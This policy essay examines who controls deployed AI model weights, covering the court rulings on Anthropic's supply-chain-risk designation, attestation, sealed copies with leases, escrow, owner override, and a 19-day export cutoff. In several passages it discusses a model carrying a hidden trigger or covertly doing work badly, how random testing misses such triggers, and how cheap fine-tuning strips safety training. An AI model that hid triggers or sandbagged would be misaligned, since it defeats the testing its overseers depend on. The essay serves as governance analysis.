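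Most of the legal argument was about the verb "manipulate". FASCSA's definition covers sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions and extracting data, and then adds "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the whole list was about hostile actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority disagreed and took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something for any reason, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also thought courts owe the department more deference when it assesses national security. CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic and dislikes the result, but it quotes the opinion at length.

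Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation, also considered the legislative history, and reached the opposite conclusion. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. Under the majority's definition, she argued, a contractor that is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" on how its product functions would be certain to manipulate the product, and so would count as a supply chain risk as soon as the department found the restrictions unreasonable.

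Henderson's argument is stronger. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" both imply bad intent, although "extract data" is more neutral and gives the majority some support. The broad meaning also covers too much, because every developer skilfully arranges how its model behaves by training it. The definition would therefore do little to separate a dangerous supplier from a normal one, and that distinction would depend mainly on the department's judgment about whom to trust.

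The majority's theory requires Anthropic to be both "willing and able," in her phrase. Anthropic was willing to insist on its limits, but on Lin's findings it could not enforce them on a model already in service. It could enforce them only by building them into a model before delivery.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against an earlier, temporary order from Lin, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

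### How far the rulings conflict

Lin found that Anthropic couldn't reach the running copy, and the D.C. Circuit majority's fear about Claude's design is consistent with that. The majority's finding about design doesn't imply a kill switch, though someone who reads only the outcome might think the court had found one.

The courts do disagree about training and the next version. Both considered whether Anthropic might deliver a model that secretly or persistently refused to do its job. Lin required a concrete reason to expect this and found none, while the D.C. Circuit accepted the department's prediction as reasonable. The disagreement comes partly from the statutes, since "subvert" is a harder standard to meet than "manipulate" in the majority's neutral sense. The rest comes from how much evidence each court required before accepting a prediction about national security.

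The rulings also conflict over the Constitution. Lin found retaliation, while Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not gone beyond any limit in FASCSA "or the Constitution". Even on this point, the rulings only partly overlap, because Lin also judged the ban across all federal agencies and the order to contractors, which went far beyond the FASCSA exclusion.

As a technical matter, the majority was right that a developer can shape a model's behaviour without later access to it. But the example in its central finding, a model that won't perform necessary tasks, is one of the easier problems to catch. Testers can give the model those tasks and see whether it refuses. If it does, the department can reject that version and keep the old one. A model that appears to cooperate but does the work badly is much harder to catch. A supplier that objects publicly seems no more likely to build such a model than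 one that keeps its objections private.

At the oral argument in May, Katsas raised the more general concern that "the model is still unpredictable," Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. That is true of Claude and of whatever model replaces it.

### A checklist of evidence

The department designated Anthropic before anyone had worked out what the company could do. A holder could find out most of that by asking five questions, which it should ask about every company that handles the copy, not only the developer. The last column gives the answers for Claude on the department's systems, as far as Lin's order provides them.

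| Question | Evidence to ask for | Influence it reveals | Claude on the department's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys? | A list of every decryption key, licence and lease, with expiry dates | Running copy | Anthropic can't shut the model down, so it presumably holds no key that the model needs |
| Who can log in? | Accounts, network routes and access logs, including partners' | Running copy | Anthropic can't; the order doesn't cover partners' staff |
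| Who signs updates? | The signatures the machine accepts, and a record of who approved each version | Next version | Anthropic supplies new models; the department approves them |
| What stops working without the vendor? | The results of a long disconnection and a restart | Running copy and next version | The current model keeps working; new ones stop coming |
| What can the holder test? | Test prompts, results, and any access to the weights | Training | Realistic prompts before each deployment |

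In the disconnection test, a model that keeps running for a week after someone unplugs the network may still depend on the vendor, because it may have its key in memory or time left on a lease. The holder should therefore cut every route to the vendor, wait until the longest lease would have expired, restart the machine and repeat a set of ordinary tasks. With a 90-day lease this takes three months, unless the holder can safely move the clock forward. Gemini on a customer's premises would fail the test within the hour, as Google intends, while Claude on the department's systems would pass, according to Anthropic's account.

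A check for logins has to cover more than the developer's own accounts. When a model runs in a partner's cloud, a developer with no login can still ask the partner to withdraw the model or change its settings. This kind of cooperation can help the holder, as it did when Anthropic and its partners fixed the CDC's problem together. To rule out unwanted withdrawals or changes, a holder has to know what the partner has agreed to do at the developer's request.

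The holder can use a signature to check who approved a file, but not whether the approval was wise. The department's strongest protection is its ability to decline a new model. This protection weakens if an office sets its systems to accept new versions automatically, or if the old model becomes so outdated that refusing the next one is no longer realistic.

Testing is the hardest item to judge, because a test can only reveal behaviour that it triggers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 10,000 of the prompts that the department will send. By the same formula that applies to fingerprints, a thousand random test prompts have only a 9.5% chance of including a bad case, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. The testers also have to notice that the answer is bad, which is harder with a subtly wrong calculation than with a refusal. A developer that wanted to hide something would choose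 a trigger that testers were unlikely to think of, and then even a million random prompts might miss it.

Lin only had to decide whether the government had shown that the department's tests couldn't catch a trigger like that, and the government had offered no evidence. An engineer preparing to install the next model would need better evidence than the court did about whether tests could catch one, ideally from tests written by people with no ties to the developer.

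### Which file is running, and how it will behave

Lin's account of the evidence doesn't mention attestation, the signed statement from a chip about what it is running. Attestation could still have settled part of the dispute. A customer can use it as well as a developer, to check a machine that a contractor or a cloud company runs on its behalf. (On a machine that it runs itself, the customer can simply compute a checksum of the file.)

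The department could test a version of Claude and record a measurement of its weights. The cloud provider would then run the model on hardware that measures the weights as it loads them and reports a signed result. If the two measurements matched, the department would know that neither Anthropic, the provider nor an intruder had replaced the file it tested. Regular checks of this kind would address much of Michael's fear that somebody might alter the model during an operation.

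The measurement has to include the weights as well as the software that runs them, and the department has to do the comparison itself or choose who does. Somebody also has to read the software, because an approved program that shuts the model down on a command from outside will still produce a valid attestation.

Attestation can show that the machine in service is running the file that was tested, but not how that file will behave. The test results apply to that machine only as far as the tests were thorough. If Anthropic had trained a hidden trigger into Claude and the testers had missed it, the chip would report the correct file every morning, both before and after the trigger went off. Attestation also wouldn't make a model with no hidden trigger more predictable, which was Katsas's concern.

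Sealing the weights makes checking harder for the holder, because a customer that can't examine the weights or watch the software at work has to rely more on prompting the model and on the developer's description. Before accepting a sealed model, a government would do well to insist on thorough testing, with its own experts reading the software, and then use attestation to confirm that nothing has changed since.

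## Deciding who should have the last word over a copy

A government that accepts a sealed model lets somebody else decide when the model stops working. If the developer hands over readable weights instead, the government can do what it likes with them. In a disagreement, one side can overrule the other unless both have given that power to a third party. People were already arguing about which side should have that power in the early 2000s, when computer companies planned to put similar hardware into home PCs.

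### The case for the developer

A safeguard doesn't protect anyone from a holder who can remove it and wants to cause harm. Fine-tuning removes safeguards cheaply, and once one person posts the altered weights, nobody else has to repeat the work.

Sealing lets a developer send its model to places where it would never send a readable copy. Petrie and colleagues argue that sealing could protect models from misuse while "enabling widespread deployment to less-trusted jurisdictions and end users", who would also get private access. Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an anonymous blog post, argued similarly about PCs that critics were comparing a restricted service with an unrestricted version of it, when without the hardware the service might not have been offered at all.

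Restrictions on a machine's owner can also protect other people. Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, credits Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, with the example of a car's odometer. The owner shouldn't be able to wind it back before selling the car, because the buyer relies on it. A model's refusals similarly protect people who have no contract with the developer or the holder.

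This argument is weaker if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Gomes describes how Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undermine GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A developer can at least screen the examples customers upload and close their accounts, which it can't do with a readable copy on someone else's machine.

The argument also covers only some of the seven powers. It gives a developer good reason to keep holders from reading the weights, changing them or passing them on. It doesn't show that the developer should be able to shut a copy off, because a sealed copy can run on a key that never expires. The developer needs another reason for that, such as the risk that someone will discover a dangerous ability in the model after delivery.

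### The case for the holder

Microsoft, Intel and their partners called their plan for PCs "trusted computing". Seth Schoen worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, divided the plan into four features:

- memory that other programs can't read;
- a protected path from the keyboard to a program and from the program to the screen;
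- storage that only the original program on the original machine can unlock;
- remote attestation.

Schoen thought all four could improve security but objected to attestation as the companies had designed it, because outsiders could use it to enforce rules against a computer's owner. Microsoft's MSN website, for example, had briefly blocked rival browsers. Users got around the block by making their browsers identify themselves as Microsoft's, which attestation would have prevented.

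Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, responded to the promise that trusted computing (TC) would improve security by asking "security for whom?" He warned that "whoever controls the TC infrastructure will acquire a huge amount of power", and that courts or government agencies could take over the remote control companies had built for themselves. He also expected customers to find it harder to switch suppliers. A law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients would need each client's permission to move its files to another company's software. Similarly, a hospital that fine-tunes a sealed model can't take the result to another supplier.

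Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, asked in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, "Who should your computer take its orders from?" He thought it foolish to accept a supplier's restrictions even after studying them, because "you can't even expect the deal to stand still". Once a customer depends on the program, the supplier can change the terms. A developer that renews a customer's key every day could change them at each renewal.

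Unlimited Freedom replied that nobody has to accept the deal. Schoen had already argued that people would face enormous pressure to provide attestations if the services they needed required them. Events have partly supported him. In 2015 Stallman judged the security chips in PCs harmless because companies had failed to make attestation work with them. By 2022 he had decided that newer chips were not harmless, and he pointed out that some banking apps will not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, because of Google's attestation service.

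A server that a hospital buys to run one sealed model is a milder case than a home PC, because the hospital alone still controls its other computers. How much pressure the hospital is under depends on what other models it could run. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, describes the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. That overstates their quality a little, since the best closed models are still some months ahead, but a hospital that mainly wants to summarise notes may not need the best model.

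### What an owner override would do

Schoen proposed a fix he called owner override. Someone physically present at the machine, with the owner's credentials, could make it attest to any software the owner chose. An intruder or a virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal changes the owner didn't know about. A company could still use attestation to check its employees' computers, because the company would hold the owner's credentials.

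Suppose a hospital has a sealed model and its administrators want the weights. They replace the approved software with a version that copies the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. On today's hardware, this changes the measurements, so the key server doesn't release the key. With an override, an administrator at the machine enters the owner's credentials and makes the chip report the approved measurements. The chip signs them together with the server's fresh random number. The signature and the certificates linking it to the chip maker are genuine, so the key server can't distinguish this report from a true one and sends the key to the altered software.

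The hospital regains its authority, but the developer can no longer rely on the machine's attestations, because the owner could make the machine report that the approved software is running when it isn't. The developer would have to trust the owner, and if it does, it has much less need to seal the weights. Sealing them would still give some protection against hackers who don't have the owner's credentials.

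Schoen acknowledged that with an override, people would still lose control of their data once it was on an adversary's machine, and that some new uses of attestation, such as preventing cheating in online games, would be ruled out. He thought the advantages outweighed these losses because an override would take away nothing that PCs could already do. With model weights, though, the whole purpose of attestation is to control what the recipient can do.

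Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) welcomed the idea of letting owners misreport what their machines are running, because it would preserve most of trusted computing's security benefits. Unlimited Freedom compared it to fixing certificates "by allowing anyone to forge them". That comparison overstates the problem, because owners could misreport only their own machines. But when a customer holds a copy of the weights, the customer's machine is the one the developer needs accurate reports from.

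An override could also work against the customer. If a ministry rents machines from a cloud company, it might use attestation to confirm that the company is running the file the ministry tested. Because the company owns the machines, an override would let it fake the result.

In *Owner Override*, Stefan Bechtold (2003) suggested a legal rule as an alternative. Machines would always attest truthfully, but a company could refuse to deal with one only for security reasons. A developer could then withhold a key because the firmware was out of date, but not because the hospital had also bought a rival's product. Bechtold recognised that companies could disguise commercial motives as security concerns, and he was unsure which approach was better. For weights, his rule seems more useful than an override because the developer can still rely on the attestation. A holder can secure it without legislation,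 through a contract that lists the acceptable grounds for refusing a key.

### Nineteen days without a model

Anderson told a conference in Berlin that a future American president might have two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to switch off China's PCs. Someone in the audience asked about the button for Europe.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user, so it disabled both models for everyone, though older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig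 reports that the government was worried about a way to bypass safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, which Anthropic considered a narrow problem.

Customers who had bought the models through a cloud company also lost access. AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic didn't need a login to AWS's machines to have the models withdrawn.

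The department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments reported by The Next Web, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Baran (2026), the department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Switching to another American developer might not have helped, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

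These models ran on servers belonging to Anthropic and its partners. If a similar order also stopped the developer from renewing keys, its effect on a sealed copy on a customer's premises would depend almost entirely on the lease. The table assumes that renewals stop for the same 19 days.

| Arrangement | Effect of a 19-day stop |
|---|---|
| Half-hour heartbeat | Off for almost the whole period |
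| One-day lease | Off for at least 18 days |
| Ninety-day lease, renewed at the last moment | A 21% chance (19/90) of any interruption |
| Ninety-day lease, renewed with a quarter left | No interruption, since at least 22.5 days always remain |
| Readable copy | No interruption |

An order that lasted six months would stop every sealed copy in the table.

A dispute over email shows that a supplier can also put pressure on a customer without switching anything off. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, and its prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account. Krytyka Polityczna's *At America's mercy. What if Trump ordered us to turn off Gmail?* (2026) recounts that Microsoft denied cutting him off and blamed the court. The Dutch press later reported that Microsoft had told the court what to do, and that the whole organisation's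 email might have been at risk if the court did not comply.

Reiners thinks Europe's fear of an American "kill switch" is overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty reaction with the only tool available, and thinks a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have better ways than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. But he also reports that the EU asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models when it joined a US-led supply chain alliance that month, and didn't get even an informal promise. He may be right about the motive, but a customer still lost the model for 19 days, whatever the motive was.

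### Handing the decision to a third party

In an escrow arrangement, the developer deposits a key with an independent agent, who releases it if certain events happen, such as the developer going out of business. Software companies have long made similar arrangements for their source code. With model weights, the two sides also have to decide what the agent does when such an event happens. If the agent gives the holder the decryption key, the holder can read the weights. If the agent instead takes over the key server and keeps renewing leases, the copy keeps running but the holder still can't read the weights. In that case the agent also needs the list of approved measurements and someone competent to update it.

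Escrow protects a holder well against a developer that fails or behaves unreasonably, but less reliably against a government. An agent in the developer's country has to obey the same orders as the developer, and American export rules can apply to American technology abroad, so a foreign agent may have to comply too. An agent also gives thieves another place to steal the key from.

A right to use the model that nobody can revoke would avoid these problems, but it needs technical backing. If the copy depends on a half-hour heartbeat, a perpetual licence only gives the holder a claim for damages after the copy stops. A key with no expiry date lets the holder restart the copy for as long as the machine and a local key server work, but the developer then can't withdraw the copy if it turns out to be dangerous.

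Gomes would require several parties to approve any enforcement action through the hardware, much as using some nuclear weapons requires more than one authorised person. Regional bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN would run attestation for their members. Rules would lapse unless the parties renewed them, and civil society groups could inspect the records and challenge decisions. The proposal resembles flexHEG's quorum but gives more protection to people outside the governments that hold the keys.

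### Testing *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes bases this proposal on an argument against restricting access to open weights. Countries without large data centres can't train their own leading models, so they depend on weights that others publish. If governments restrict those weights and offer no alternative, he argues, users will turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds or suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can oversee them. He concludes that governments should let weights circulate and build the rules into the hardware.

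One of Gomes's proposed rules conflicts with his own definition of open weights. He defines them as weights that people can run and adapt "without ongoing dependence on a centralized provider". Yet he proposes that models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, roughly today's leading ones, "must be bound to attested deployment instances" so that nobody can copy them without permission. Such a model isn't open by his definition, because its holder depends on whoever approves the instances. The rule also restricts how people deploy models, although he writes that his rules don't.

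The rule also works only if nobody publishes the weights in readable form, because chips already in use and ordinary consumer hardware would run a readable copy without attesting to anything. Gomes replies that rules on new chips will cover a growing share of computing. That is a fair answer for the largest models, which need data-centre hardware, but not for the small models that he says people already run on their own computers.

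His evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere is real but indirect. He cites a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned public AI tools. These cases involved hardware controls and workplace rules, not restrictions on open weights. The smuggling also suggests that rules built into new chips would create a market for old ones.

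The argument holds up better for weaker models. Leaving their weights open gives poorer countries models they can use without anyone's permission. For the strongest models, Gomes has described a way to share authority over sealed copies. In his design, a machine that misses a check-in loses some of its abilities instead of shutting down, a feature that would improve any such arrangement.

### Terms to settle before handover

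The developer and the holder can agree in advance on how the last word will be used, whichever of them has it. For each term of that agreement, the holder should find out whether the machine enforces it or the developer only promises to honor it.

If the developer becomes insolvent, nobody may be left to renew the lease. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a customer keep using some licensed intellectual property, including trade secrets, after an insolvent supplier abandons the contract, but it doesn't oblige anyone to run a key server. The customer needs an escrow agent that can run one. Triggering the escrow after renewals have failed for a set number of days is safer than triggering it on insolvency, because courts in some countries won't enforce clauses that depend on insolvency.

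Sanctions are harder to plan for, since a developer can't promise to disobey its government. The holder can only rely on protections that don't require the developer to act later, such as a long lease, a key already on site, or a different model ready to use. The contract can also require the developer to interpret an order narrowly and tell the holder about it immediately, if the law allows.

When someone finds a security flaw, the developer will want to quickly stop approving the old software, especially if the flaw exposes the weights. But the holder needs time to test the replacement. The two parties can agree on a short deadline for serious flaws, a longer one for the rest, and who decides which flaws are serious.

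A missed update may be the holder's fault, the developer's or nobody's, and the software can't detect which, so it should respond the same way in every case. It could warn the holder well before the lease expires, then allow only essential tasks for a few weeks before erasing the key. This would also delay a deliberate shut-off by the same few weeks.

Policy changes caused much of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. To keep Stallman's deal from changing, the contract can fix the usage rules for each version when the holder accepts it, so that new rules apply only to later versions. The contract can also apply Bechtold's idea by including a closed list of reasons for which the developer may refuse a key. The developer will probably want the list to include serious misuse, and someone will then have to decide what counts as serious misuse.

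### A hospital and a foreign ministry

Suppose a European hospital wants a model to summarise patients' records. It worries mainly about leaked records, a faulty update, and bad advice from the model. It has a small IT department and wants a supplier that will fix problems and take responsibility for them.

A sealed copy suits this hospital. The records stay on its premises, and a hacker who takes over its network still can't easily read what the protected machine is processing. The hospital has little need to retrain the model. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, as Gomes explains, a business that substantially modifies a product can take on a manufacturer's liability for defects, so the hospital might be safer leaving the weights alone. It should insist on approving each new version, because a model that its doctors have tested shouldn't change overnight. A 90-day lease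 that renews when a quarter of its term is left would have kept the model running through a stop like the one in June. For a longer stop, the hospital could keep a smaller open model ready or have staff write the summaries themselves.

A foreign ministry in a medium-sized European country wants a model to translate and analyse diplomatic cables. The ministry may be negotiating with the government that can give orders to its supplier. Unlike the hospital, whose risk of an outage is about the same every week, the ministry is most likely to be cut off during a dispute with that government, when it most needs the model. Average reliability is therefore of very little use to the ministry, because a leased model that is available 99% of the year could be unavailable in the week that matters.

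The ministry should therefore choose a readable copy on its own isolated network, even if that means a weaker model. An American developer may refuse to supply one, or its government may forbid it. The ministry could then negotiate with a European developer such as Mistral AI, or download a published model. A Chinese model would avoid an American off-switch, but the ministry would have to worry about what the developer trained into the weights. Even on an isolated network, where it couldn't send cables abroad, the model could still mistranslate them.

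| Event | Hospital with a sealed copy | Ministry with a readable copy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer becomes insolvent | An escrow agent renews the lease | The copy keeps running; the ministry maintains it |
| Sanctions or an export order | At least 22 days of use, then a fallback model | The copy keeps running, but new versions may stop |
| A security flaw | The developer fixes it; the hospital tests and installs the fix by a deadline | The ministry's own staff have to find and install a fix |
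| A missed update | A warning, then essential tasks only | Nothing stops, and nothing forces anyone to update |
| A change of policy | Applies only to versions the hospital accepts later | Applies only to versions the ministry accepts later |

An owner override would let the ministry make a sealed machine report whatever it liked, but this would do the ministry little good, because a developer that knew about the override wouldn't send its model there. To stay independent, the ministry also needs engineers who can secure the server and test the model. If one of them steals the weights, the developer might not supply the next version. For routine work such as summarising foreign newspapers, the ministry could still rent a better American model and accept the risk of losing access.
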